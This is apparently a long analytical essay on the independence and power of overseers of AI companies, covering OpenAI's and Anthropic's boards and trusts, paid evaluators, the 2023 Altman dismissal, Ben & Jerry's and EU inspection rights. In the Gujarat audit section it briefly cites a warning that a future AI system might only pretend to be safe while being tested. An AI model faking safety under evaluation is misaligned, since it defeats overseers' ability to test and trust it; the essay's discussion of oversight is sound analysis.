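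OpenAI said an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Whichever is right, employees who can't tell where the company draws the line have a reason to say less to outsiders, and perhaps to directors too.

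The three researchers addressed an open letter to OpenAI's directors and the SSC, among others, and the company's research leaders published the reply (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). In the letter, they said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). If so, some directors were already in direct contact with the people investigating the incident, and lost that contact when management dismissed the researchers. Later in October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

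SB 53 might not have protected the conversations with METR, because its list of recipients does not include outside research organisations. It might also not protect a report to Kolter, the SSC's chair. He sits on the Foundation's board but not the PBC's, so OpenAI could argue that he has no authority over the PBC's employees. A researcher who wanted to be sure of the law's protection would be safer telling a manager or the attorney general than Kolter, even though his committee can halt a release.

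## Whether the overseers are independent of management

Zico Kolter does not sit on the PBC's board, which may leave employees who report concerns to him without legal protection but also puts some distance between him and the executives he oversees. An overseer can be independent of management in employment (not working for the company), in finances (having no income or wealth that depends on it), and in selection (not owing the position to the people they oversee).

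An overseer can be independent of management in one respect but not in others. If a chief executive picks a retired judge for a safety committee, the judge has no job or shares at the company but owes the seat to the chief executive. An engineer whom the staff elect to the board owes management nothing for the seat but depends on it for a salary. A foundation might appoint a director without consulting management but choose someone whose own business runs on the company's models. Stock exchanges define an independent director mainly by employment and business ties, so a director can qualify even if the chief executive suggested the appointment.

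An independent overseer has fewer reasons to give way to management, but may still be incompetent or sincerely agree with management.

### How a successful chief executive gets a friendlier board

A board's independence can change each time a seat falls vacant. In the model in Hermalin and Weisbach's *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998), the board revises its opinion of the chief executive's ability after seeing how the company performs. It then either finds a replacement or bargains with the chief executive over pay and who fills the vacant seats. Chief executives want directors who will not watch them closely, because close monitoring makes dismissal more likely. The better a chief executive has performed, the harder it is to find someone as good, and the more the board concedes.

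A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a chief executive is worth either 10 more or 10 less to the company than a typical replacement. Suppose also that filling a board vacancy with a strict director instead of a friendly one raises the board's chance of detecting and replacing a bad chief executive by 20 percentage points.

| Chance that the chief executive is good | Average loss if the chief executive leaves | Value of the strict director |
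|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 8 | 0.2 |

At 50%, the chief executive has no leverage, and the board insists on the strict director. Once good results raise the chance to 90%, the strict director is worth only 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.2, so a board that fears losing 8 accepts the friendly one.

That is a sensible bargain if directors only have to detect poor chief executives, because the results that give a chief executive leverage also make a poor one less likely. Safety is different because strong sales don't make preventing an accident less valuable. Suppose the strict director would also have a 3% chance of preventing an accident that costs 100, which adds 3 to the director's value. The board would still give way, since 3.2 is less than 8, but it would give up much more.

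Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023 resembles this bargain, although his leverage came from staff and investors who backed him. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that two of the three directors who had fired him resigned. Fortune reports that Altman selected the current board himself. This can't be entirely right, because Adam D'Angelo was on the board that dismissed Altman and is still a director. The Foundation's directors also formally choose their own successors, but a chief executive whom the company can't risk losing may influence those choices.

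Hermalin and Weisbach expect boards to add independent directors after poor results, so boards do not always become friendlier to management. Jesse Fried, the law professor who drew lessons for OpenAI from Ben & Jerry's, told Fortune that anyone judging OpenAI's structure should imagine successors to the present directors "who are not as congenial."

### OpenAI's two boards

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the PBC. The OpenAI Report Card calls this a structural conflict of interest, because these directors owe loyalty to the charity while serving on a PBC board that has strong reasons to seek returns for investors. Their duties conflict less over safety, where PBC directors must also consider only the mission.

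The more serious problem is that shared directors review their own decisions. Directors who approve a launch plan at the PBC are unlikely to object to it at the Foundation. The Foundation can remove the PBC's directors, but nine of the 11 people voting would be deciding on their own seats or those of close colleagues. The restructuring agreements require shared directors to take yearly training on their duties to each board. Not For Private Gain notes that the PBC's own chief compliance officer delivers this training with outside counsel, so the directors learn their duties partly from an officer of the company they oversee.

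The Foundation's need to know the PBC's business justifies sharing a few directors, but hardly nine of 11. Shared directors hear of the PBC's plans early and understand the commercial choices behind a release. They can also carry out the Foundation's wishes without a dispute between two boards. A fully separate board might be as poorly informed as the one whose members learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. However, directors can learn about a business without voting on its decisions. Kolter observes the PBC's meetings, and other Foundation directors could do the same.

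Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, but many more lack financial independence. Not For Private Gain lists commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six of the ten people who were Foundation directors in early September 2026.

| Director | Commercial tie |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
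| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Runs the digital bank Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs the financial company BNY, an OpenAI customer |

All six also sit on the PBC's nine-member board, which must have a majority of independent directors. Eight of the nine are independent if only employment counts against independence, but only three are if every tie in the table counts. The agreements let the PBC's board decide which ties count, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose the standard it uses.

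Some of these ties are weak. Nubank has more than 135 million customers and BNY is over 240 years old, so neither company's future is likely to depend on when OpenAI releases a model. Both could also buy from a competitor and have reason to want models that behave reliably. Sierra is more exposed, because OpenAI's models are part of what it sells.

A director's investments can create a sharper conflict. According to the Report Card, about two months after the restructuring OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held personal stakes. D'Angelo was one of the SSC's four members in 2024, when it gained the power to delay launches. A supplier of computing power does better when OpenAI grows quickly, so a committee member with shares in one could lose money by slowing OpenAI down. Altman has holdings worth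 more than $2 billion across roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. He isn't expected to be independent of management, but the other directors have to police his dealings, and several have business interests of their own.

Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026. The OpenAI Foundation emphasised their experience leading global institutions through technological change, and Taylor said it would be invaluable as OpenAI served more businesses. Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, which should help him question a risk assessment. The announcement doesn't mention either of them having experience in AI safety.

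Paul Christiano, whose appointment OpenAI announced on September 9, is a very different choice. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in the same field. He joined the Foundation's board and the SSC, but is only a non-voting observer at the PBC. Jordan News reports that he has also said the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Management would be unlikely to have sought someone with that view if it wanted a compliant committee.

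The restructuring agreements required a second Foundation-only director by late October. The Report Card calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum, and apparently a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. Even if that was the motive, he can now vote against management. Two Foundation-only directors out of 11 can do little on the full board, but the committee that can halt a release is much smaller. If its four members from late 2025 still serve, he has one of its five votes.

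Christiano also has a conflict of interest in his other job, as a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) relays criticism that AI companies recruit senior officials to influence regulation. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself at the center from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This protects the center's independence but deprives the center of his expertise on the subject he knows best.

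### Anthropic's trustees and directors

Anthropic's trustees have strong financial independence. They hold no equity and take no share of profits, and Anthropic pays them only for their time and service. They are less independent in how they are selected, because they choose their successors "in consultation with Anthropic" (Anthropic, 2026).

Consultation lets management recommend or criticise each new candidate. Of the original five trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains, so Anthropic has probably had a chance to comment on every other current trustee. Management's influence over appointments depends on how readily the trustees defer to it, which outsiders can't observe.

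The prospectus puts AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise, but none of the trust's four members made a career in technical AI safety research. Ben Bernanke, who joined in 2026, is a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Shah's background is in global health, and Richard Fontaine's is in national security. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is a former judge who helped to lead a California working group on frontier AI models. Christiano, one of the original trustees, had made a career in technical safety research, but he left in April 2024 for the government's AI safety institute, according to *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He now helps to oversee Anthropic's main competitor. Trustees without such a background may still rely on management to explain what a test result means, even if they have no obligations to it.

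The trust has mostly chosen experienced executives as directors. It appointed Jay Kreps, who has since left, and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, now the board's lead independent director according to KSL. Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and Chris Liddell followed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that at least one of the trust's directors has shown no visible concern with existential risk. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, makes a reasonable case for Narasimhan, who has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines and, as a drug company executive, is used to holding back a product until the trials are finished.

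The trustees' financial independence does not extend to the directors they choose. Financial Express reports that, under a policy adopted in September 2026, Anthropic will pay directors who are not employees $100,000 a year in cash and, from the 2027 annual meeting, $325,000 a year in stock. So about three-quarters of their pay will rise and fall with the share price. A 10% fall would take $32,500 off a year's award, which would matter little to a billionaire like Hastings but more to an academic safety researcher, especially after several years of awards. Rich directors are harder to influence with stock, but a trust that chose only rich directors would exclude many of the people who know most about AI risk.

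Management also has a say in four of the seven board seats, through the founders' votes and Daniela Amodei's place on the nominating committee. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, a chief executive gains such influence by performing well, but Anthropic's management has it regardless of how the company performs.

### Evaluators who need the company's goodwill

Boards and trustees can compensate for limited expertise by asking outside evaluators to test a model or investigate an incident. But the company often selects these evaluators, pays them, or decides what they may see, and each of these powers gives it a way to discourage an unwelcome report.

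Refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent. METR has said that it takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission to examine unreleased models and internal records. OpenAI decided which week of the Hugging Face incident METR and Redwood Research would study. An evaluator that expects to need access again has a reason to be tactful.

A company can also close or ignore an oversight body it has created. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes an advisory council that Google shut down a week after announcing it, following protests about some of its members. At Axon, which makes police equipment, nine of the 11 members of an ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-armed drones in schools without consulting the board. The members were independent enough to resign,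 but they had no power to make Axon consult them.

A simple inequality describes the temptation for a paid evaluator. Let B be the profit the evaluator expects from the client's future business and would lose by reporting a failure. Let q be the chance that somebody rechecks the work, and f the evaluator's loss if the recheck exposes a false pass. A false pass pays when

B > qf.

Suppose keeping the client is worth B = 50 to an evaluator, a recheck has a q = 0.1 chance of exposing a dishonest report, and the penalty if exposed is f = 100. Dishonesty that keeps the client then gains the evaluator 50, against an expected loss of 10. If someone other than the client assigns the next job, B falls to zero, and even an occasional recheck makes honesty the better choice.

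### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) tested a reform of this kind in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Plants normally choose and pay their own auditors, who send the results to the state regulator.

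The two-year experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team repeated a random sample of the auditors' pollution readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

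Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution, while independent readings showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement does not simply reflect the reform attracting more honest firms.

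Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator could order a plant to close or have its water and electricity cut off.

This is strong evidence that the way auditors get and keep their work can corrupt what they report. The effect of any single remedy is less clear, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecking together. An AI company that paid into a common fund but still picked its own evaluator would copy only part of the reform, and B in the inequality would remain above zero.

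Some of the reform would transfer easily to AI. A second team can rerun a test of a model's hacking ability under the same conditions, as Gujarat's second team repeated a pollution reading. Someone outside management can also assign evaluators and set their fees. But Gujarat's auditors measured known pollutants against numerical limits, while AI evaluators often have to judge whether a test would reveal a danger at all, and two honest teams may disagree. Schuett and colleagues also warn that a future system might only pretend to be safe while developers test it. Repeating the same test would then repeat the original mistake.

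Random assignment also requires enough qualified evaluators, and few groups can investigate a frontier model. METR examined OpenAI's incident, and Anthropic also planned to use METR for an independent review of its own. If evaluators rotated at random among a few companies, each would soon work for the same client again and might still hesitate to offend it. Each new team would also have to learn complicated systems from the beginning, and more outsiders would have access to sensitive models.

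Not For Private Gain notes that the restructuring agreements already entitle the attorneys general to retain experts at the OpenAI Foundation's expense, so the Foundation would pay for experts it did not choose. Such experts would not need OpenAI's approval to be hired again, but they would still need access to the company's models and records.

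## What it costs to use a right against management

Overseers who are independent of management may be willing to oppose it but unable to withstand the consequences. OpenAI's nonprofit board learned this when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. The board clearly had the legal power to do so, because its directors fully controlled the operating company. Fried and Reiter quote a notice advising investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Five days after the dismissal, Altman was on his way back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

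### Five days in November 2023

Evidence from Musk's lawsuit describes Altman's dismissal as a slow decision that had more to do with his honesty than with any one product, whereas early accounts often presented it as a sudden clash between safety and commerce. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was then its chief scientist and a director, testified that he had spent about a year gathering proof against Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of sworn evidence he gave in October 2025, shows that he waited because he thought removal was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left.

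The independent directors (Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) asked Sutskever for a memo, and he wrote them one of 52 pages. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to shut the discussions down.

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she described a pattern involving his candour and his resistance to oversight. So the directors used their power over who ran the company because they no longer trusted what Altman told them, not because they wanted to stop a particular release.

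According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), the directors voted 4–0 on Friday, November 17, to dismiss Altman and told him in a video call at noon. Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that Altman testified he called it "a terrible way to execute it" and that the directors answered that it was too late to stop. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. It also removed Greg Brockman as its chair but wanted to keep him as OpenAI's president. He resigned that day. Murati became interim chief executive and, by Brockman's account, was the only member of management who had known about the dismissal beforehand. Microsoft, the largest investor, had a few minutes' notice.

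Over the weekend, investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital campaigned for Altman's return. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought that could be true in extreme circumstances, but not in these.

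He also recalled a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which they would take over OpenAI. He opposed it, while the other directors were more supportive. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. By Monday, Microsoft had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there, and OpenAI's staff had sent the board their letter. About 670 of 700 employees had signed it, according to an early count. Fried and Reiter give 700 of 770, or 91%. The signers, who included Murati and Sutskever, threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. They said Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone.

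Under the terms announced on November 22, Altman and Brockman regained their executive posts but not, at first, their board seats. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. Fan and Nguyen note that the employees' letter had proposed Taylor. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reports that on November 21, while negotiating his return, Altman was asking Microsoft executives about possible directors. Microsoft later received the right to appoint a board observer.

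Sutskever said in court that he changed sides because the turmoil might destroy OpenAI, and he called his vote to bring Altman back "a Hail Mary". At the time, he had seemed to change his mind about the dismissal itself. Fortune (2023) reported that he publicly said he deeply regretted his part in it and threatened to quit. The reason he gave in court is narrower, and it leaves open what he then thought of Altman's honesty.

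### Where the costs came from

Management produced only part of the pressure on the board. It had helped create some of that pressure years earlier, for ordinary business reasons, and it deliberately used some during the dispute.

| Source of cost | Management's part |
|---|---|
| Staff who could leave together | Used it, by rallying staff and discussing when to send their letter |
| Employees' wealth in OpenAI shares | Helped create it before the dispute, then benefited |
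| A partner able to take the team | Helped create the dependence, then used Microsoft's offer |
| Loss of investors | Benefited during the dispute, then used it to argue for restructuring |
| Personal attack and legal expense | Created much of it |

The employees' threat was partly organised from above. In a text shown at the trial, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the staff letter, according to The Verge (2026). Murati, Brad Lightcap and Jason Kwon, all senior executives, signed the letter, so the staff could see which side their superiors had taken. This does not mean that Altman wrote the letter or that the signatures were insincere.

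A pending share sale gave many employees a financial reason to care about Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's valuation had nearly tripled in a year by the time a sale went through in February 2024, so shares worth $1 million a year earlier would have grown to about $2.8 million, ignoring dilution. OpenAI presumably paid staff in shares to attract and keep them, but this also meant that any threat to the company's value threatened their savings.

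Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave believable. Under agreements OpenAI had signed, it had invested $13 billion, supplied custom-built supercomputers and obtained a licence to OpenAI's technology. Within 24 hours of Altman's dismissal, it had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire his team, and it estimated that hiring them would cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar.

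Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and described the hiring plan as a contingency. Musk's lawyer argued that Nadella had been instrumental in the reinstatement (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports both accounts). Which account is right matters for judging Microsoft's conduct, but it made little difference to the board's position. The open offer of jobs made the protest a credible threat, even if Microsoft would have preferred never to honour it.

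Some of the cost in lost investment came later. In a May 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of the company's unusual governance. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, which published details of the letter, points out that Bloomberg had reported one of those rounds as oversubscribed. OpenAI had a reason to stress investors' reluctance because it was defending a plan to restructure. But the concern was real, since SoftBank had invested $30 billion with the right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring did not happen.

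The directors also faced pressure as individuals. Toner said an OpenAI lawyer told her that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately, because the dismissal might bring the company down (Fortune 2023). Kwon, the chief strategy officer, made a similar argument to the board. Both arguments were legally weak. Fried and Reiter conclude that the nonprofit's directors apparently had no obligation except to carry out its mission. But a director who hears such a warning during a crisis, perhaps without her own lawyer, may not be confident enough to ignore it.

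These personal consequences can last for years. Sutskever was still answering lawyers' questions about the memo almost two years later. He thought OpenAI was probably paying for his own lawyers, though he was not sure, and he still had a financial interest in the company. A company can therefore pay a former director's legal bills as well as frighten a director with legal claims.

### Why the board gave way

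An employee could sign the letter without trusting Altman. Let A be the value to the employee of OpenAI with Altman back, B the value of OpenAI under a new chief executive, and q the chance that the company survives without him. If a collapsed company is worth nothing, and the signature helps to bring Altman back, the employee signs when

A > qB.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A = 6 and B = 10, so the employee would prefer a new chief executive. At q = 0.5, the right side is 5, which is less than A, so the employee signs anyway. At q = 0.8, it is 8, and the employee refuses. But q depends on how many colleagues the employee expects to leave, so the same staff could have ended up either signing or refusing, depending on what they believed about one another in the first few days.

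One explanation of the reversal is that no governance structure could have prevented it, because q was bound to be low when nearly all employees could move to Microsoft and had money at stake. The Harvard Law Review's account of "superstakeholders" is consistent with this view. The number of signatures and the speed of Microsoft's preparations also support it, but this evidence comes from a single confrontation, during a share sale, in which the board had done little to persuade anyone. It doesn't show that a better-prepared board would also have lost.

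There is good evidence that this board prepared badly. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" because the directors were inexperienced in board matters, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Much of his memo relied on what Murati had told him. He had not checked her account of the GPT-4 Turbo episode with Kwon, who was central to it, and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. The memo suggested several people for the directors to interview, but he knew of no discussion about interviewing them.

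The directors then failed to win over the people whose support they needed. Nadella testified that they never explained the dismissal to him, according to The American Bazaar. Toner blamed Murati for not telling her team that her own complaints were a significant factor in the dismissal. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". In the signing rule, open support from Murati could have raised q by giving staff a familiar leader to stay for, and lowered A by explaining what was wrong with Altman.

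Sutskever's evidence deserves somewhat less weight because he had a stake in the company and OpenAI's own lawyer drew out most of the criticism, though he was also criticising his own work. The need for secrecy is a stronger objection to the criticism. Every extra interview increased the risk that Altman would hear of the plan, so thorough preparation might have been impossible. But the directors could have written a fuller explanation, settled who would run the company and agreed with Murati what she would say without telling anyone new.

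A third possibility is that employees sincerely thought the dismissal was wrong. In their letter, they attacked the board's conduct and rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe. OpenAI's lawyers later told California's attorney general that there was "zero support" for calling the staff's reaction a cash grab.

A former employee who had signed the letter called this "a blatant lie" and said, "People had millions of dollars on the line, myself included." Staff had repeatedly discussed what the crisis would do to the share sale. According to this person, many of them did not really trust Altman even then, but thought the only alternative to signing was the death of the company. This is one anonymous account, but it is useful evidence because it comes from a signer who admits to the financial motive, and it describes the kind of employee who signs at a low q. It is also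 compatible with sincere concern, since people may want to save a company for both its mission and their shares.

OpenAI probably has records that would help separate these explanations. If employees with few shares signed as readily as those about to sell millions of dollars' worth, money was not the main reason. If most signatures came after Microsoft's offer, the offer probably mattered more than anger at the board. Internal messages could show whether staff were asking for reasons that the directors might have given them. An anonymous survey of signers who have since read the trial evidence would also help, although memories change and many signers still own shares.

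The claim that no governance structure could have withstood the pressure is the hardest to test, because that would take a case in which a well-prepared board dismissed a popular chief executive under similar financial pressure. For now, the explanation with the best direct support is that the board prepared badly, since Sutskever, Altman and Nadella all criticised how it acted. But the share sale and Microsoft's offer made the consequences of its mistakes far worse than they would have been at an ordinary charity.

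### Ben & Jerry's against Unilever

At Ben & Jerry's, the independent directors opposed the owner, Unilever, rather than the staff. They oversaw the social mission and held nine of the 11 board seats, and the board could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand's integrity. But Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom employees ultimately answered.

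In July 2020 Ben & Jerry's board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. The company's Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, kept selling there, apparently because Israeli law barred sellers from refusing customers because of where they lived. A year later Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence, a decision that would have taken effect at the end of 2022.

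The board could not even control the announcement. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, had the company add that it would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors had not wanted to make that promise and disowned it in a statement to NBC.

According to Fried and Reiter, Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion over a very short period around the time of the announcement. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure isolates the cost of the boycott, because Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time.

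In June 2022 Unilever got around the directors' control of the licence by transferring the Israeli business outright to Zinger, including the Hebrew and Arabic branding. The independent directors sued, then settled that December. They later accused Unilever of breaking the settlement. In a second lawsuit in 2024, they alleged that it had threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members personally. Unilever denied the claims.

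Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new business, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, in December 2025. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit on Ben & Jerry's board that counted past service, which removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two members appointed by the parent company. In early 2026, the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

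Fried and Reiter blame the independent directors, who they think went beyond a historical mission on matters such as sustainable farming. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) blames the structure, which leaves a subsidiary with a social purpose exposed to an unchecked parent company. These criticisms can both be right, because the directors may have stretched their mandate and Unilever could also defeat them with powers they did not share. At OpenAI the board had those powers itself, so its defeat is better evidence of what it costs to use a legal right than of gaps in the right.

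### Does using a right defeat its purpose?

Fried and Reiter argue that both boards caused "double trouble" by harming or endangering investors and achieving the opposite of what they wanted. Zinger can now sell the ice cream permanently. At OpenAI, Altman stayed, and the directors and several researchers thought to care most about safety left.

The claim is stronger for Ben & Jerry's. Zinger depended on a licence that could expire before the announcement, and he owned the business afterwards. Still, the directors won some concessions. In the settlement and a later amendment, Unilever promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective or otherwise benefit its farmers, and another $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups. The directors later complained that Unilever had not kept these promises. Fried and Reiter treat such payments as a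 further cost that the directors extracted from the company, but for directors who cared about Palestinians, they were at least a partial success.

It is much harder to say what would have happened at OpenAI if the board had not dismissed Altman. He ran the company before and after the dismissal, so his return by itself shows only that the board failed. To show that the dismissal made matters worse, one would need to know how safe OpenAI would have become without it. The directors would have kept their seats, but they would have been overseeing a chief executive they did not believe. Sutskever might also have left anyway. He testified that he resigned in 2024 because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better.

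The best evidence that using a right can put it at risk comes from OpenAI's nonprofit board. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that investors balked at nonprofit control after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and that OpenAI then planned to end that control to reassure them. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general. Its need for capital would have put pressure on nonprofit control anyway, but the dismissal seems to have brought the nonprofit closer to losing it.

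Two cases can't establish a general rule. A right that works half the time has a one-in-four chance of failing both times in two independent uses. The sample also favours visible disasters and leaves out disputes that Unilever and the independent directors settled in private, such as the one over the Vermont plant. If such private successes were common, the failure rate per use would be much lower than the failure rate per company. Fried and Reiter stress that they have only two examples of guardians whom investors could not remove, and do not claim that such guardians always fail.

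A reasonable decision can also turn out badly. Suppose a dismissal has a 40% chance of gaining 10 and a 60% chance of losing 5. Its expected value is 4 − 3 = 1, so it is worth attempting even though it will probably fail. The OpenAI directors may have misjudged their odds, since they did not foresee the employees' reaction, but the outcome alone does not prove that they did.

### Delaying a release instead

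Holding back a model should usually do a company less harm than dismissing its chief executive. A delay preserves most of the company's value and leaves everyone in their posts, so there is no ousted leader for employees to follow or a partner to hire. The overseers can also adjust a delay in a way they can't adjust a dismissal, by choosing two weeks rather than two months or by ending it once they have the evidence they wanted.

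OpenAI's board controlled the company in 2023 and could have ordered a delay, but that would not have solved its main problem, which was that the directors doubted what Altman told them. Directors who hold a model back until it passes a review have to trust whoever tells them it has passed. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure needed the organisation's leaders to keep the board informed. When a board can't trust what those leaders tell it, it may have to replace the chief executive before its smaller powers are of any use.

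A company could make delays easier by treating them as routine. Employees who had seen three delayed releases without a crisis would have good reason to expect the company to survive a fourth (a higher q in the signing rule). Overseers would learn what evidence to request and how to explain a refusal. Management would find it harder to present an ordinary delay as a coup. OpenAI's safety committee requested delays and met no pushback, which is consistent with this, although management may not have minded waiting.

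A committee that uses its right routinely could also learn to ask only for what management will readily grant. Fried told Gioino that getting a trust's agreement can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business, so frequent small delays may use up the goodwill the committee will need when it seeks a serious one.

The directors of Ben & Jerry's had settled their earlier disputes in private, so investors and the public had never seen them overrule Unilever and had no reason to regard it as normal. This may be why habit did not protect the directors in 2021. OpenAI's committee has the same problem as long as the company does not publish the committee's delays. Publishing them would let employees and investors get used to the committee's power before it has to stop a release on which a great deal of money depends.

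## Regulators' rights to inspect models and demand documents

Regulators can oppose management at less risk to themselves than a company's own directors can. A walkout by OpenAI's staff could not remove California's attorney general from office, and no investor can withdraw money from the European Commission, the European Union's executive arm. But regulators start with less information than directors because they do not attend the company's meetings or read its internal messages. They have to get this information from the company, and only some of them can require the company to provide it.

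### Four kinds of access

Published reports usually reveal the least, because the company chooses what to include beyond what the law requires. An official who can ask questions chooses the subject, but the company still writes the answers. Compelled documents reveal more, because employees usually wrote them before they knew that an official would read them. Hands-on testing lets an agency watch what a model does, including behaviour that the company's staff never noticed.

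| Access | Who has it by law | Who has it only by consent |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Everyone, where a law such as California's SB 53 prescribes them | Readers of anything further, such as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack |
| Answers to questions | European Commission | Most other governments, researchers and journalists |
| Documents under compulsion | European Commission, California's attorney general, US Federal Trade Commission | Nobody, by definition |
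| Hands-on testing | European Commission | The American and British AI institutes, and evaluators such as METR |

OpenAI agreed to the information rights that California's attorney general holds under the restructuring agreements, but it can't withdraw from them alone. On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

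The American and British governments test models by agreement with the developers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute, has similar arrangements. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

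Voluntary agreements let the institutes work directly with a company's engineers, whereas an agency that uses legal powers is likely to deal with the company's lawyers. But the agreements do not let either institute delay a release until its tests are finished, or demand a model that the company does not want to share. Access is therefore least reliable when management expects a bad result. A company may hesitate to refuse a government that is also a large customer, but only for as long as that government cares about the tests.

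### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the widest legal access. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, became enforceable on August 2, 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a model's provider. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating large-scale risks. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the EU market.

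*Article 92* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission's requests for access to a model to state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

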